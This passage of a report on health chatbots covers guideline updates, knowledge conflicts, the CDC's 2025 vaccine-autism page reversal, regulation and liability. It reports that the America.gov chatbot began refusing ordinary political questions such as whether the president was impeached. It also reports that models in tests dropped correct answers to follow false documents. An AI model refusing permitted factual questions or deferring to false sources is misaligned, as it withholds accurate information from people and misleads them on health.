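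The main results come from the full-evidence condition, in which the model has everything it needs. GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it is consistent with the new recommendation. Full incorporation means it includes every clinically important part of the change, such as who qualifies and at what dose.

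| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models. It nearly always identified that the advice had changed, but it fully incorporated the change only 77.9% of the time. About one in 12 of its answers was inconsistent with the guideline it was given. The gap between recognition and full incorporation was at least 20 percentage points for every model. Larger versions of the same model usually gave better answers, but they did not reliably have a smaller gap.

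One change that Guan and colleagues found shows how a model could apply only part of a revision. It concerns "watch and wait" for rectal cancer, in which doctors monitor patients closely instead of operating. In 2021, a Spanish guideline reserved this approach for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025, the guideline advised doctors to present it as an option to patients who had no detectable cancer after presurgical treatment, if doctors had documented this well.

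A model that read both versions might write, "Watch and wait is now an accepted alternative to surgery for rectal cancer after initial treatment." This reflects the change but omits the condition that makes the option safe, so a patient who still has a tumour might think it applies to them. Or the model might offer watch and wait to the right patients but only within a trial, which mixes the new advice with the old.

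In ChronoEvo, omission seems to have been a much bigger problem than outdated advice. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied in most detail, failed to incorporate the change fully in 41.5% of its answers but retained outdated advice in only 5.9%. Outdated advice was most common when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed (10.7%) and least common when the recommendation was new (3.0%). Long recommendations were also much harder to incorporate fully than short ones.

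Part of the gap may therefore reflect brevity. The models were told to answer directly and concisely, and the grader marked answers down for omitting any important detail. A doctor who summarised a long recommendation in two sentences might fail the same test. Even so, some omissions were serious. Two physicians, an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, graded 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the change, and that 61 of those were clinically wrong.

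The physicians' grades also provide some check on the automated grading, since GPT-5 helped build the benchmark as well as grade it. GPT-5 judged that 57.3% of these answers fully incorporated the change, compared with 52.0% for the physicians. The sample was chosen to include extra cases of difficult types, so its error rates do not apply to the whole benchmark.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help by telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers with outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence hardly changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. A prompt that asked for every condition, dose and exception might make the answers more thorough, but they didn't test one.

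ChronoEvo leaves out the earlier steps of retrieval, such as finding the right guideline and recognising which version is current. A patient's chatbot has to handle these too, but it usually gets only the new text, so it doesn't have to reconcile two versions.

### Putting the change into the weights

A developer could instead change what the model has learned. The most thorough way is to train a new model on newer text, but that text still contains old pages, which usually outnumber the recent ones. The developer can remove outdated pages or give recent ones more influence during training. Vladika and colleagues suggest that this may be why Llama 3.3 favoured the latest answers over outdated ones more than any other model did, but its developer, Meta, hasn't published enough about the training data to confirm it.

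Knowledge editing is quicker. Its methods find and adjust the weights that most affect how a model outputs a particular fact, leaving most of the model unchanged. This suits a fact that stands by itself, such as the name of a country's president. Zeng and colleagues cite research on whether such an edit carries over to related questions and to conclusions that depend on the fact.

Guideline changes make that problem harder. After an edit about watch and wait, a model would also have to change its answers about whether a patient needs surgery if scans no longer show a tumour, and which check-ups to expect. If the edit affected only the wording it targeted, the model could give new advice to one patient and old advice to another. There would also be many edits to make, because the 308 guideline updates in ChronoEvo average 5.5 changes each.

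Before editing a model's weights, a developer needs a reliable list of what has changed in medicine. Guideline bodies have to provide much of that list, through documents such as NICE's update records. A retrieval system can use the same records without editing the weights, and it can show the reader the date of each change.

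## What happens when the official source is wrong or disputed

A retrieval system with a fresh index picks up every revision of a page, including bad ones. The search finds passages on the right subject and the citation shows where they came from, but neither checks whether the institution was right. Most errors in official pages are minor or arise because the page is out of date. In November 2025, however, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its position on whether vaccines cause autism, one of the most heavily studied questions in medicine.

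### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to tell parents that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or any vaccine ingredient. Good Morning America quoted the old wording when it disappeared. The last version with that wording, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), was dated 30 December.

On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced the text of *Autism and Vaccines* but kept the title. *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the agency's long-standing position that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also says health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

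The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading stays because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy. Cassidy, a physician, backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary only after Kennedy promised not to take such statements down. The page therefore contradicts itself, and software that cuts it into passages could give a model the heading without the footnote, or the new claim without the heading.

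Kennedy told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, according to the health magazine POZ, and nobody asked the CDC's developmental disability group for its views. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) reports that former CDC leaders and current officials said career staff neither took part in the revision nor knew about it.

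The government justifies the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. On the new page, the CDC argues that the old statement broke this law and that federal agencies spread it to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A health department spokesman called the revision a "common-sense update".

### What the evidence supports

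The revised page is right on one point. Official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. Nobody has tested every infant vaccine separately for such a link, so the old blanket statement went somewhat further than those reviews.

But researchers have tested the specific ways vaccines were supposed to cause autism. They looked at the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, then at a mercury-based preservative, then at aluminium salts and the number of vaccines given, and found no association. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

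No study can "rule out" a link between vaccines and autism by the standard on the CDC's new page, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero. A large study can still show that any effect must be tiny. A Danish study of 657,461 children, published in 2019, found that vaccinated children had 0.93 times the rate of autism of unvaccinated ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. The upper limit is a 2% increase. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so that would be roughly two extra cases per 10,000 children.

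The CDC's new page makes a weak case for suspecting aluminium. One of its sources compares the rise in autism diagnoses with the rise in vaccine aluminium over the same years, but anything else that became more common in those decades would show a similar correlation. The page also cites a Danish study of more than 1.2 million children, which found no association between aluminium and autism. The CDC picked one result from the study's supplement, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram among children born from 2007 to 2018. The editor of the journal that published the study noted that the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect, and about half of them would point towards harm.

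Scientific bodies rejected the change almost at once. Kressly said that anyone repeating the myth was misinformed or trying to mislead parents. The Autism Science Foundation and the Coalition of Autism Scientists also objected, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). A World Health Organization review that year again found that vaccines do not cause autism, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

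The revised text was still on the page on 23 July, when Pezzulo (2026) quoted its opening claim in a blog post, *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*. The page promises updates from a new federal assessment of the causes of autism, but Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that by mid-August Kennedy's research had produced no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

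A change like this can do damage without persuading many people outright. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) describes an April 2025 poll in which 63% of US adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who believed false claims were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccines, though it's unclear from the poll which came first.

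### A chatbot limited to official sources

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering "only from official government sources". It uses Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok models to answer from about 29,000 government websites, and links to the pages behind each answer, according to The Next Web's *America.gov, the US government's AI chatbot, contradicted Trump on day one* (2026). The General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, runs the chatbot. In this report's terms, the chatbot is a retrieval system with a closed corpus and one publisher.

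On the first day, the restriction to official sources mostly helped accuracy, because federal statistics and reports are often good sources and the model followed them. President Trump had claimed in August that the country was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. Popular Information's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) reports that America.gov answered that no such requirement existed, that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines mean fewer injections than diseases covered. America.gov also contradicted the president on grocery prices, climate change and the 2020 election.

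Some answers then changed within hours. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026) found in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* that while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began to refuse "political questions", including whether he had ever been impeached. Popular Information found that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon, and answered similar questions that evening. A day later the chatbot was still correcting Trump on inflation but would no longer discuss past elections, according to AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). AFP could not establish whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated".

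Health questions are a harder test, because many of the official answers come from agencies that Kennedy runs. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the site 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some right and others wrong. At an event on the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's.

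If a parent asks a system that answers from vetted sources whether vaccines cause autism, and its search returns the CDC page, the model can write that a link has not been ruled out. The page supports that sentence, so the answer would get full marks for faithfulness and citation precision, which developers use to judge grounding. An answer that vaccines do not cause autism would score badly against the same page, although it is much closer to the truth.

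The chatbot's answers are also less well documented than the CDC page. Anyone can compare the page's old and new text because libraries and activists kept copies. The only answers the public has from the chatbot's first morning are those that reporters and politicians happened to record.

### Whether the model follows the passage or its weights

How a model handles an inaccurate page depends partly on what it learned in training. A disagreement between a retrieved passage and the weights is called a knowledge conflict. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token from the whole prompt, and both the passage and the weights affect the result, with no separate step for choosing between them. Training on thousands of pages that state vaccines do not cause autism makes the model more likely to say so, and a retrieved passage stating the opposite makes it less likely to.

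Koopman and Zuccon (2023) ran an early test in *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear*, asking ChatGPT whether various treatments work. It was right 80% of the time when given the question alone, but only 63% when the prompt also contained evidence for or against the treatment. Some of that evidence was wrong, and the model often changed a correct answer to agree with it.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured the effect more carefully, with more than 1,200 questions on subjects that included drug doses, news and sports records. Each model first answered from its weights. The researchers then changed the correct answer in a document, gave the model that document and asked again. When the answer was a number, they multiplied it by factors from 0.1 to 10. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's false one over 60% of the time.

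Models were more likely to keep their own answer when they were more confident in it, as measured by the probability they had given to the tokens of their first answer. They were also more willing to accept a slightly wrong number than an absurd one, which is unfortunate for medicine because a dose that is 50% too high can be dangerous and still look plausible.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple fix that compares each model's confidence in its two answers and keeps the more confident one. This made the models more accurate overall, but it works only where confidence is informative, which it wasn't on She and colleagues' specialist medical questions.

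*HealthContradict* (2025) tests how models handle conflicting medical documents. It contains 920 health questions with answers checked by experts, and each question comes with two documents that take opposite sides. The researchers gave models the correct document, the incorrect one or both. Models with extra training on biomedical text did well partly because of their greater knowledge, but also because they were better at using the correct document and resisting the incorrect one. It therefore seems that developers can improve a model's resistance to bad sources.

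Models are also more likely to accept a false medical claim when the text looks official. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models false medical claims in different settings. The models accepted about 32% of the claims overall, but nearly 47% when the claim appeared in a realistic hospital discharge note and only 9% when it came from a Reddit post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the most reliable model accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims and the least reliable more than half. Discounting a stranger's post is sensible, but an inaccurate page from a public health agency also looks official, so it has the same advantage as the discharge note.

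A model's knowledge of medicine offers much less protection against an error in the corpus when the developer tells it to use only that corpus. Lewis and colleagues told their models to use only the NICE passages, and the models nearly always did.

A general-purpose chatbot would probably resist the CDC page's statement on autism. Institutions and journalists have been refuting the autism claim for more than two decades, so the refutation is firmly encoded in the model's weights. The models in the Pfizer researchers' test rejected every vaccine myth, even when the user claimed that experts believed it. A chatbot would be much less likely to resist a wrong dose on an obscure page.

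### When deference helps

The same readiness to defer to a source lets a model pick up changes in medicine made after its training ended. In Zeng and colleagues' ChronoEvo benchmark, the strongest model recognised nearly every change it was shown. But a model can't easily tell a well-founded reversal from a politically ordered one, because both contradict most of its training text.

A small calculation shows when deference pays. Take yes-or-no questions on which the page and the weights disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let r be the share of these conflicts in which the page is right, and c the share in which the model follows the page. Then

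share of correct answers = c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

If the page is right in 90% of conflicts, a model that always follows it gets 90% right, and one that follows it half the time gets 50%. Following the page more often improves accuracy whenever the page is right in more than half of conflicts. When a particular page is wrong, the model that follows the page most often does worst.

How often the page is right in a conflict depends on how often each source is wrong. Suppose vetted pages are wrong on 2% of questions, the weights are wrong on 15%, and their errors are unrelated. The page is wrong and the weights right on 0.02 × 0.85 = 1.7% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.15 × 0.98 = 14.7%, so the page is right in 14.7/16.4, or 90%, of conflicts. If the weights improve until they are wrong on only 5% of questions, the page is right in 72% of conflicts, and at 2% it is right in half.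 These error rates are invented, and real errors overlap because models learn from the pages. Still, as models improve, the case for always following the page weakens on established medicine but stays strong on anything that changed after the model's training.

### When official sources differ between countries

Official bodies also disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, the table shows how three sets of blood pressure guidelines classify an adult whose clinic readings average 134/84.

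| Guideline | Threshold for high blood pressure at the clinic | What 134/84 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology | 130/80 | High blood pressure, stage 1 |
| European Society of Cardiology | 140/90 | "Elevated", a category below high blood pressure |
| NICE (England) | 140/90 | Not high blood pressure |

The panels had access to largely the same trials, but they differ on how much benefit justifies giving someone a diagnosis. When the American bodies lowered their threshold from 140/90 in 2017, the share of US adults classified as having high blood pressure rose from about 32% to 46%.

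If a retrieval system returns both the American and the English passages, a model that treats them as conflicting will pick one, probably the American one, because there is more American text. A model that blends them may combine one country's threshold with the other's treatment plan, a combination no guideline body has tested. A better response is to ask where the person lives, or to give both thresholds with their countries. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that every model did worse with a document for the wrong region than with no document, which is a good reason to have the model ask.

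In the United States, a parent might now get different advice on childhood vaccines from the federal government, the state and the child's pediatrician, and a system that records only the user's country can't represent those differences. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own recommendations, groups of states are working together on advice for their residents, and insurers' coverage increasingly follows the academy, as researchers told The Transmitter. In August 2026 the president also ordered changes to the childhood vaccine schedule.

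The argument about national differences can also be misused. On its revised page, the CDC casts doubt on Danish evidence about MMR because Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. Differences in national schedules are a good reason to vary advice about when to vaccinate, but a poor reason to dismiss a finding about whether a vaccine causes autism. Studies in the United States found no link either.

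### Fabricated and retracted papers

A system that searches research papers or the open web can also retrieve documents describing research that never took place. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, demonstrated this with an invented eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In 2024 Osmanovic Thunström posted two fake papers about it as preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed. They included obvious jokes, such as thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy, and a statement that the work was made up.

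Nature reported in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026) that several chatbots soon described the invented disease bixonimania as a real condition. It also misled human researchers. The journal Cureus published a paper that cited one of the preprints about the disease, and later retracted the paper. A rare invented condition is easy to pass off as real because a model's weights contain nothing that contradicts the forged text.

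Retracted papers are harder to deal with because they were once respectable. The fear that MMR causes autism began with a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield in The Lancet. The research was fraudulent, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010, but the text is still on many websites. A retraction notice normally appears on the paper's first page or in a database record. Software that copies only the body of a paper into an index, or splits it into passages, separates the text from the notice.

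Models can't be relied on to warn readers about a retracted or unreliable paper that isn't labelled as such. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious known problems, 30 times each. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or the problems. The model is small and now old. A current one with web search would probably do better, but only if it searched for retractions and known problems.

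This failure is easier to prevent than an error on a government agency's page. Databases such as PubMed mark retracted papers, so a developer can exclude them before the search, and an institution that grades its evidence should catch many of the bad papers that haven't been retracted. A closed corpus of guidelines wouldn't have contained the bixonimania papers, but it gives no protection when one of the guidelines is wrong.

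### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to compare the advice of several independent bodies. If three bodies each get 2% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, at least two of them will be wrong on the same question only about 0.1% of the time. On vaccines and autism, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the World Health Organization would outvote the CDC.

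The calculation assumes that the bodies reach their advice independently, but they often copy one another and rely on the same reviews. Majority voting also works against the first body to update its advice. When NICE added methenamine to its advice on recurrent urinary infections, a system that followed the majority could have rejected the change until other bodies caught up. Developers also have to pay for several licences and decide which bodies to include, and dropping a government agency is a political decision as well as a medical one.

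Keeping dated copies of official pages takes fewer resources. The University of North Texas keeps a January 2017 copy of the CDC page then titled *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism*. After the CDC changed the page, Pharmacy Times took the earlier wording from RestoredCDC, a site that preserves old CDC pages. A retrieval system that kept its own copies could compare versions whenever a page changed and send any reversal to a clinician before showing it to patients.

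On the CDC page, the comparison would have shown that the official reviews of infant vaccines it lists date from 1991 to 2021, all before the December 2024 version that said there was no link. No new review appeared between the two versions, and the large Danish study published in that time was reassuring. A conclusion that reverses while the evidence stays the same deserves a human check. That check would also delay real safety warnings, because they are reversals too. If a regulator withdraws a drug on a Friday, a system that holds the new page until a clinician has looked at it keeps recommending the drug over the weekend. Developers could let warnings against a treatment through at once and flag them as new, but that would also let through an unfounded warning about a vaccine.

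Evidence grades help a reader judge how well a claim is supported. The CDC's new opening claim carries no rating under GRADE or any similar scheme. On the same revised page, the CDC acknowledges that reviews found "a high strength of evidence" for no association between MMR and autism, though it then tries to discredit those studies. A system that looked for grades would find that phrase and could give it priority. But the reliability of a grade depends on who assigns it, and officials who can order a new conclusion can also order a new grade. Readers can also misread grades. A parent told that the evidence on one infant vaccine is "insufficient" may take that as a warning, when the reviewers meant that hardly anyone had studied that vaccine separately.

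Finally, a system can state the disagreement. For example, it could write, "More than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people have found no link between vaccines and autism, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advises vaccination. Since November 2025 the CDC has said on its website that a link has not been ruled out, a change the health secretary ordered and autism researchers reject." This takes about 50 words, and a parent who later comes across the CDC page will know why it differs.

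Disclosing a dispute can create false balance. The answer "experts disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" would make a dispute between nearly all researchers and a few officials look evenly split, and many parents are already undecided. An answer that mentions a disagreement has to include how much support each side has, and somebody has to judge that. Disclosure also makes answers longer, so it makes sense only where the conflict would change what a person does.

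### Whether to defer to the official body

The first argument for deferring to official sources is that a company would otherwise decide which parts of official medicine its chatbot repeats. Health agencies answer to legislatures and courts, publish their procedures, and employ specialists on nearly every subject. A chatbot's weights reflect what people wrote, and on questions where the evidence had changed, the models that Vladika and colleagues tested did no better than guessing. Most patients also need to know what their own health service will offer, and the official page is almost by definition right about that. A model that overrode official pages whenever its training text disagreed would have kept giving the old advice after many good reforms, because the old advice always has more text behind it.

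The argument against always deferring to one official source is that its errors spread to every system that relies on it. When the CDC page changed, every system that copied it repeated the error, and each copy looked well sourced. People with a fixed view can also take control of an official body, and chatbots that always defer to it would then repeat that view. A bad page does more harm when it comes from an agency with a good reputation, because people are more likely to trust it.

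Much of this dispute comes from treating the agency's name as the reason to trust a page. The pages earned trust because specialists examined the evidence and clinicians or scientists approved the text. Nobody asked the CDC's specialists about the autism page, so the agency's name on it no longer shows that it was reviewed this way. Other pages on the CDC's site may be unaffected. Maureen Durkin, a professor of population health at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's information on autism was still accurate and helpful. Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Oregon Health & Science University, said that the agency had lost its credibility and that he would trust its findings only if they came with the full data and analysis plan.

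Durkin's position is more useful to developers but takes more work to apply. They would have to trust pages one at a time, based on whether the institution followed its own procedure, which a search engine can't determine from a web address. Institutions could make this visible by publishing with each page the names of the people who approved it, the review it rests on and the reason for the latest change. NICE's update records already do part of this. The NHS website has a careful sign-off process but doesn't name the clinicians who approved a page, so outsiders would struggle to notice if someone skipped that step.

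## Who is responsible for an error

When the CDC changed its page on autism, reporters could find out who had ordered the change, and anyone could compare the old text with the new. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot has much less information for tracing the error. Accountability for a health answer has five parts: someone approves the answer, a record of it survives, readers can complain, a correction reaches everyone who needs it, and someone is liable for any harm. A source can do well on some of these and badly on others.

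### One wrong dose

A doctor might prescribe trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, to prevent repeat urinary infections in a three-year-old. NICE's usual preventive dose at that age is 25 mg at night. Its dose for treating an infection is 50 mg twice a day, four times as much per day. A parent who has lost the label might look up the dose and find an answer that gives the treatment dose for prevention. Taking that dose for months would raise the child's risk of side effects, such as too much potassium in the blood.

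If the mistake were on a new page of the NHS website, two clinicians would have approved the page and the Clinical Lead would answer for the error. Every reader sees the same wording, so a pharmacist could check exactly what the parent read. Under the NHS content policy, a service desk passes complaints to the responsible editor or clinician, and unresolved ones go to a formal complaints procedure. Staff can correct the page immediately for later readers, but the correction doesn't reach parents who have already read it or apps that copied the old text. The policy commits the NHS to openness about mistakes but doesn't require corrected pages to carry a notice.

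A model answering from its weights could give this parent the wrong dose and the next parent the right one. No clinician approved either answer. The only copies of the wrong answer are in the parent's chat history and on the company's servers. The parent can report it, but a pharmacist who types in the same question may get the correct dose, 25 mg, and conclude that the parent misread the answer.

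A small calculation shows how this affects detection. If N people a day look up the dose, a share q of them get the wrong one, and a share s of those report it, then

reports per day = N × q × s

Suppose that 1,000 people a day look up a dose on an NHS page and another 1,000 ask a chatbot, and that one in 1,000 of those who get the wrong dose reports it. If the page is wrong, it is wrong for everybody, so staff get about one report a day. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, the company gets about one report every 50 days. Each source misleads 1,000 people on average before the first report, however often the chatbot is wrong, as long as users of both are equally likely to report an error. However, one report is enough to prove the error on the page, whereas the chatbot's error would still look like a fluke.

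Once the company accepts there is a problem, it can act quickly. It can add an instruction about trimethoprim to the hidden prompt, or a filter that stops the model from giving children's doses, although a filter also blocks correct answers. Further training can change the weights, with the uneven results described earlier for knowledge editing. An instruction or filter in the company's app doesn't protect people who use other companies' apps built on the same model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

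A retrieval system can leave much better evidence than a model answering from its weights, if its builder logs the question, the passages, the index version and the answer. The log would help an investigator tell three faults apart.

| What the log shows | Who is mainly at fault | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved passage contains the wrong dose | The publisher | A new page, then a refresh of every index that copied the old one |
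| The passage is correct but is about treating an infection | The system's builder | Better labels or filters, which help only that builder's users |
| The passage gives the preventive dose and the model wrote something else | The model's maker, or a builder who didn't test the model | A check of numbers against the passage, or a different model |

The most likely fault here is that the search returned NICE's guideline on treating infections, which names the same drug and age groups. NICE could then fairly say that its page was right. The builder might blame the model for missing the word "treatment", and the model's maker might point to terms of use that make the builder responsible for testing. Each has a reasonable argument, and the parent cannot judge between them without the log.

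Logs of health questions are also sensitive, so privacy is a good reason to delete them early. But a builder who deletes them after 30 days can't use them to investigate a harm that took months to appear. Data-protection law in the UK and the EU entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. That should cover the parent's questions and the answers, but it's less clear that it covers the retrieved passages.

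### Software as a medical device

The law requires makers of medical devices to test, monitor and report, and it imposes far fewer duties on publishers. A software maker's duties therefore depend largely on whether its software counts as a device.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's latest guidance, explains how it reads the exclusion. The software has to meet four conditions:

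- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations, or support for them, to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The review condition comes close to making provenance a legal requirement. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers disclose details including the patients the software is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. A hospital tool that gave the preventive dose, named the guideline and displayed the child's age would probably qualify.

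But the exemption depends on what the software enables, so it still applies when a doctor never opens the source. Cooley, another law firm, takes the title of its analysis, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion unchecked. The FDA has also relaxed its approach and, according to Hooper Lundy, won't enforce the device rules against software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation. McDermott Will & Schulte concludes in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that more products can now reach the market without FDA review.

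Software for parents can't use the exclusion, because the statute refers only to professionals. The FDA says its device policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers, and CITI Program, a training organisation, describes decision support for these users as "generally device territory". The trimethoprim error shows why the distinction makes sense. A paediatrician who saw "50 mg twice a day" would probably recognise the treatment dose, but a parent who followed the link would find the same figure in a genuine guideline and feel reassured.

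None of this automatically makes ChatGPT a medical device. Regulators classify a product by its intended use, which they judge largely from the maker's claims, and makers of general chatbots usually state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk tools for patients. A small company that builds a dosing app for parents may therefore face device regulation for answering a question that a general chatbot can answer without being regulated as a device.

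The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks at purpose. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says a model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developers direct it only towards general purposes and make no medical claims for it, but probably is one if they develop, adapt or promote it for medical purposes. Since then, OpenAI has trained ChatGPT on physicians' feedback and given it a health section. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "only directed toward general purposes", though the MHRA's text doesn't settle how much adaptation makes a model a device.

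Intended purpose may also be the wrong test for this technology. The MHRA's AI Airlock programme tries out regulatory ideas on real products. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* acknowledges that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. A tool sold for summarising clinic notes might recommend a dose if a user asks for one.

AI with a medical purpose very probably has to meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, according to MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*. Since 16 June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have also had to collect data on how their products perform in everyday use and report serious incidents faster (HTN, *MHRA issues call for evidence on regulation of AI in healthcare*, 2025). For the parent, the difference is that somebody outside the company would hear about a serious error.

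These duties may soon get stricter. An independent commission set up by the MHRA took evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported in September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new models to start under close supervision, makers to monitor them for as long as they are in use, and the public to be able to search for safety incidents involving a particular device. HTN adds that the commission proposes financial penalties and a better Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report side effects and faulty devices. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations.

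Device rules can also slow corrections, because a maker may need approval before it changes the product. The AI Airlock has tried letting the maker of a language-model tool plan its updates in advance to allow more frequent releases, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*. The commission's main proposals concern AI-enabled medical devices, so they would change little for a general chatbot unless the MHRA classed it as one.

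The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose, but it has no American-style exclusion for tools that let doctors review the evidence. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an independent body must assess the maker before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the strictest.

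The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. The system must record events automatically, and a person must be able to oversee it. Makers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on those models, whether or not anyone uses them in medicine. The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. For a general chatbot with no medical purpose, the most relevant rule is the much lighter requirement that people know they are talking to a machine.

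### Who pays

Institutions are much better at approving and correcting information than at compensating people harmed by errors. In 1991, a US appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that a publisher had no duty to check its author's facts. The case involved two people who needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using the publisher's encyclopedia. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021 that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction.

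A parent misled by an NHS page would probably have to prove negligence, including that the NHS owed a duty of care to anyone who read the page. That is harder than suing over a wrong prescription, where the duty is clear.

The result may be different for software, at least in the EU, where a new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include a retrieval log. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, leaving the companies to settle their shares among themselves. A company also can't use the fact that a defect arose after the sale as a defense if the cause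 was its own update or its failure to issue a safety update.

But the directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product", so courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is a defect in the software or just bad information, like the horseradish tip. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, which doesn't fit an online chatbot well. American courts are still working out how to separate defective software from bad information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability claim against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

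A doctor who acts on a wrong answer may be held responsible for the error. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports that the British commission concluded that health professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI. Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), a critical campaign page, quotes Kennedy as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Under that standard, a doctor could be at fault for not consulting a chatbot, and also for believing it when it was wrong.

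### The states' suits against OpenAI

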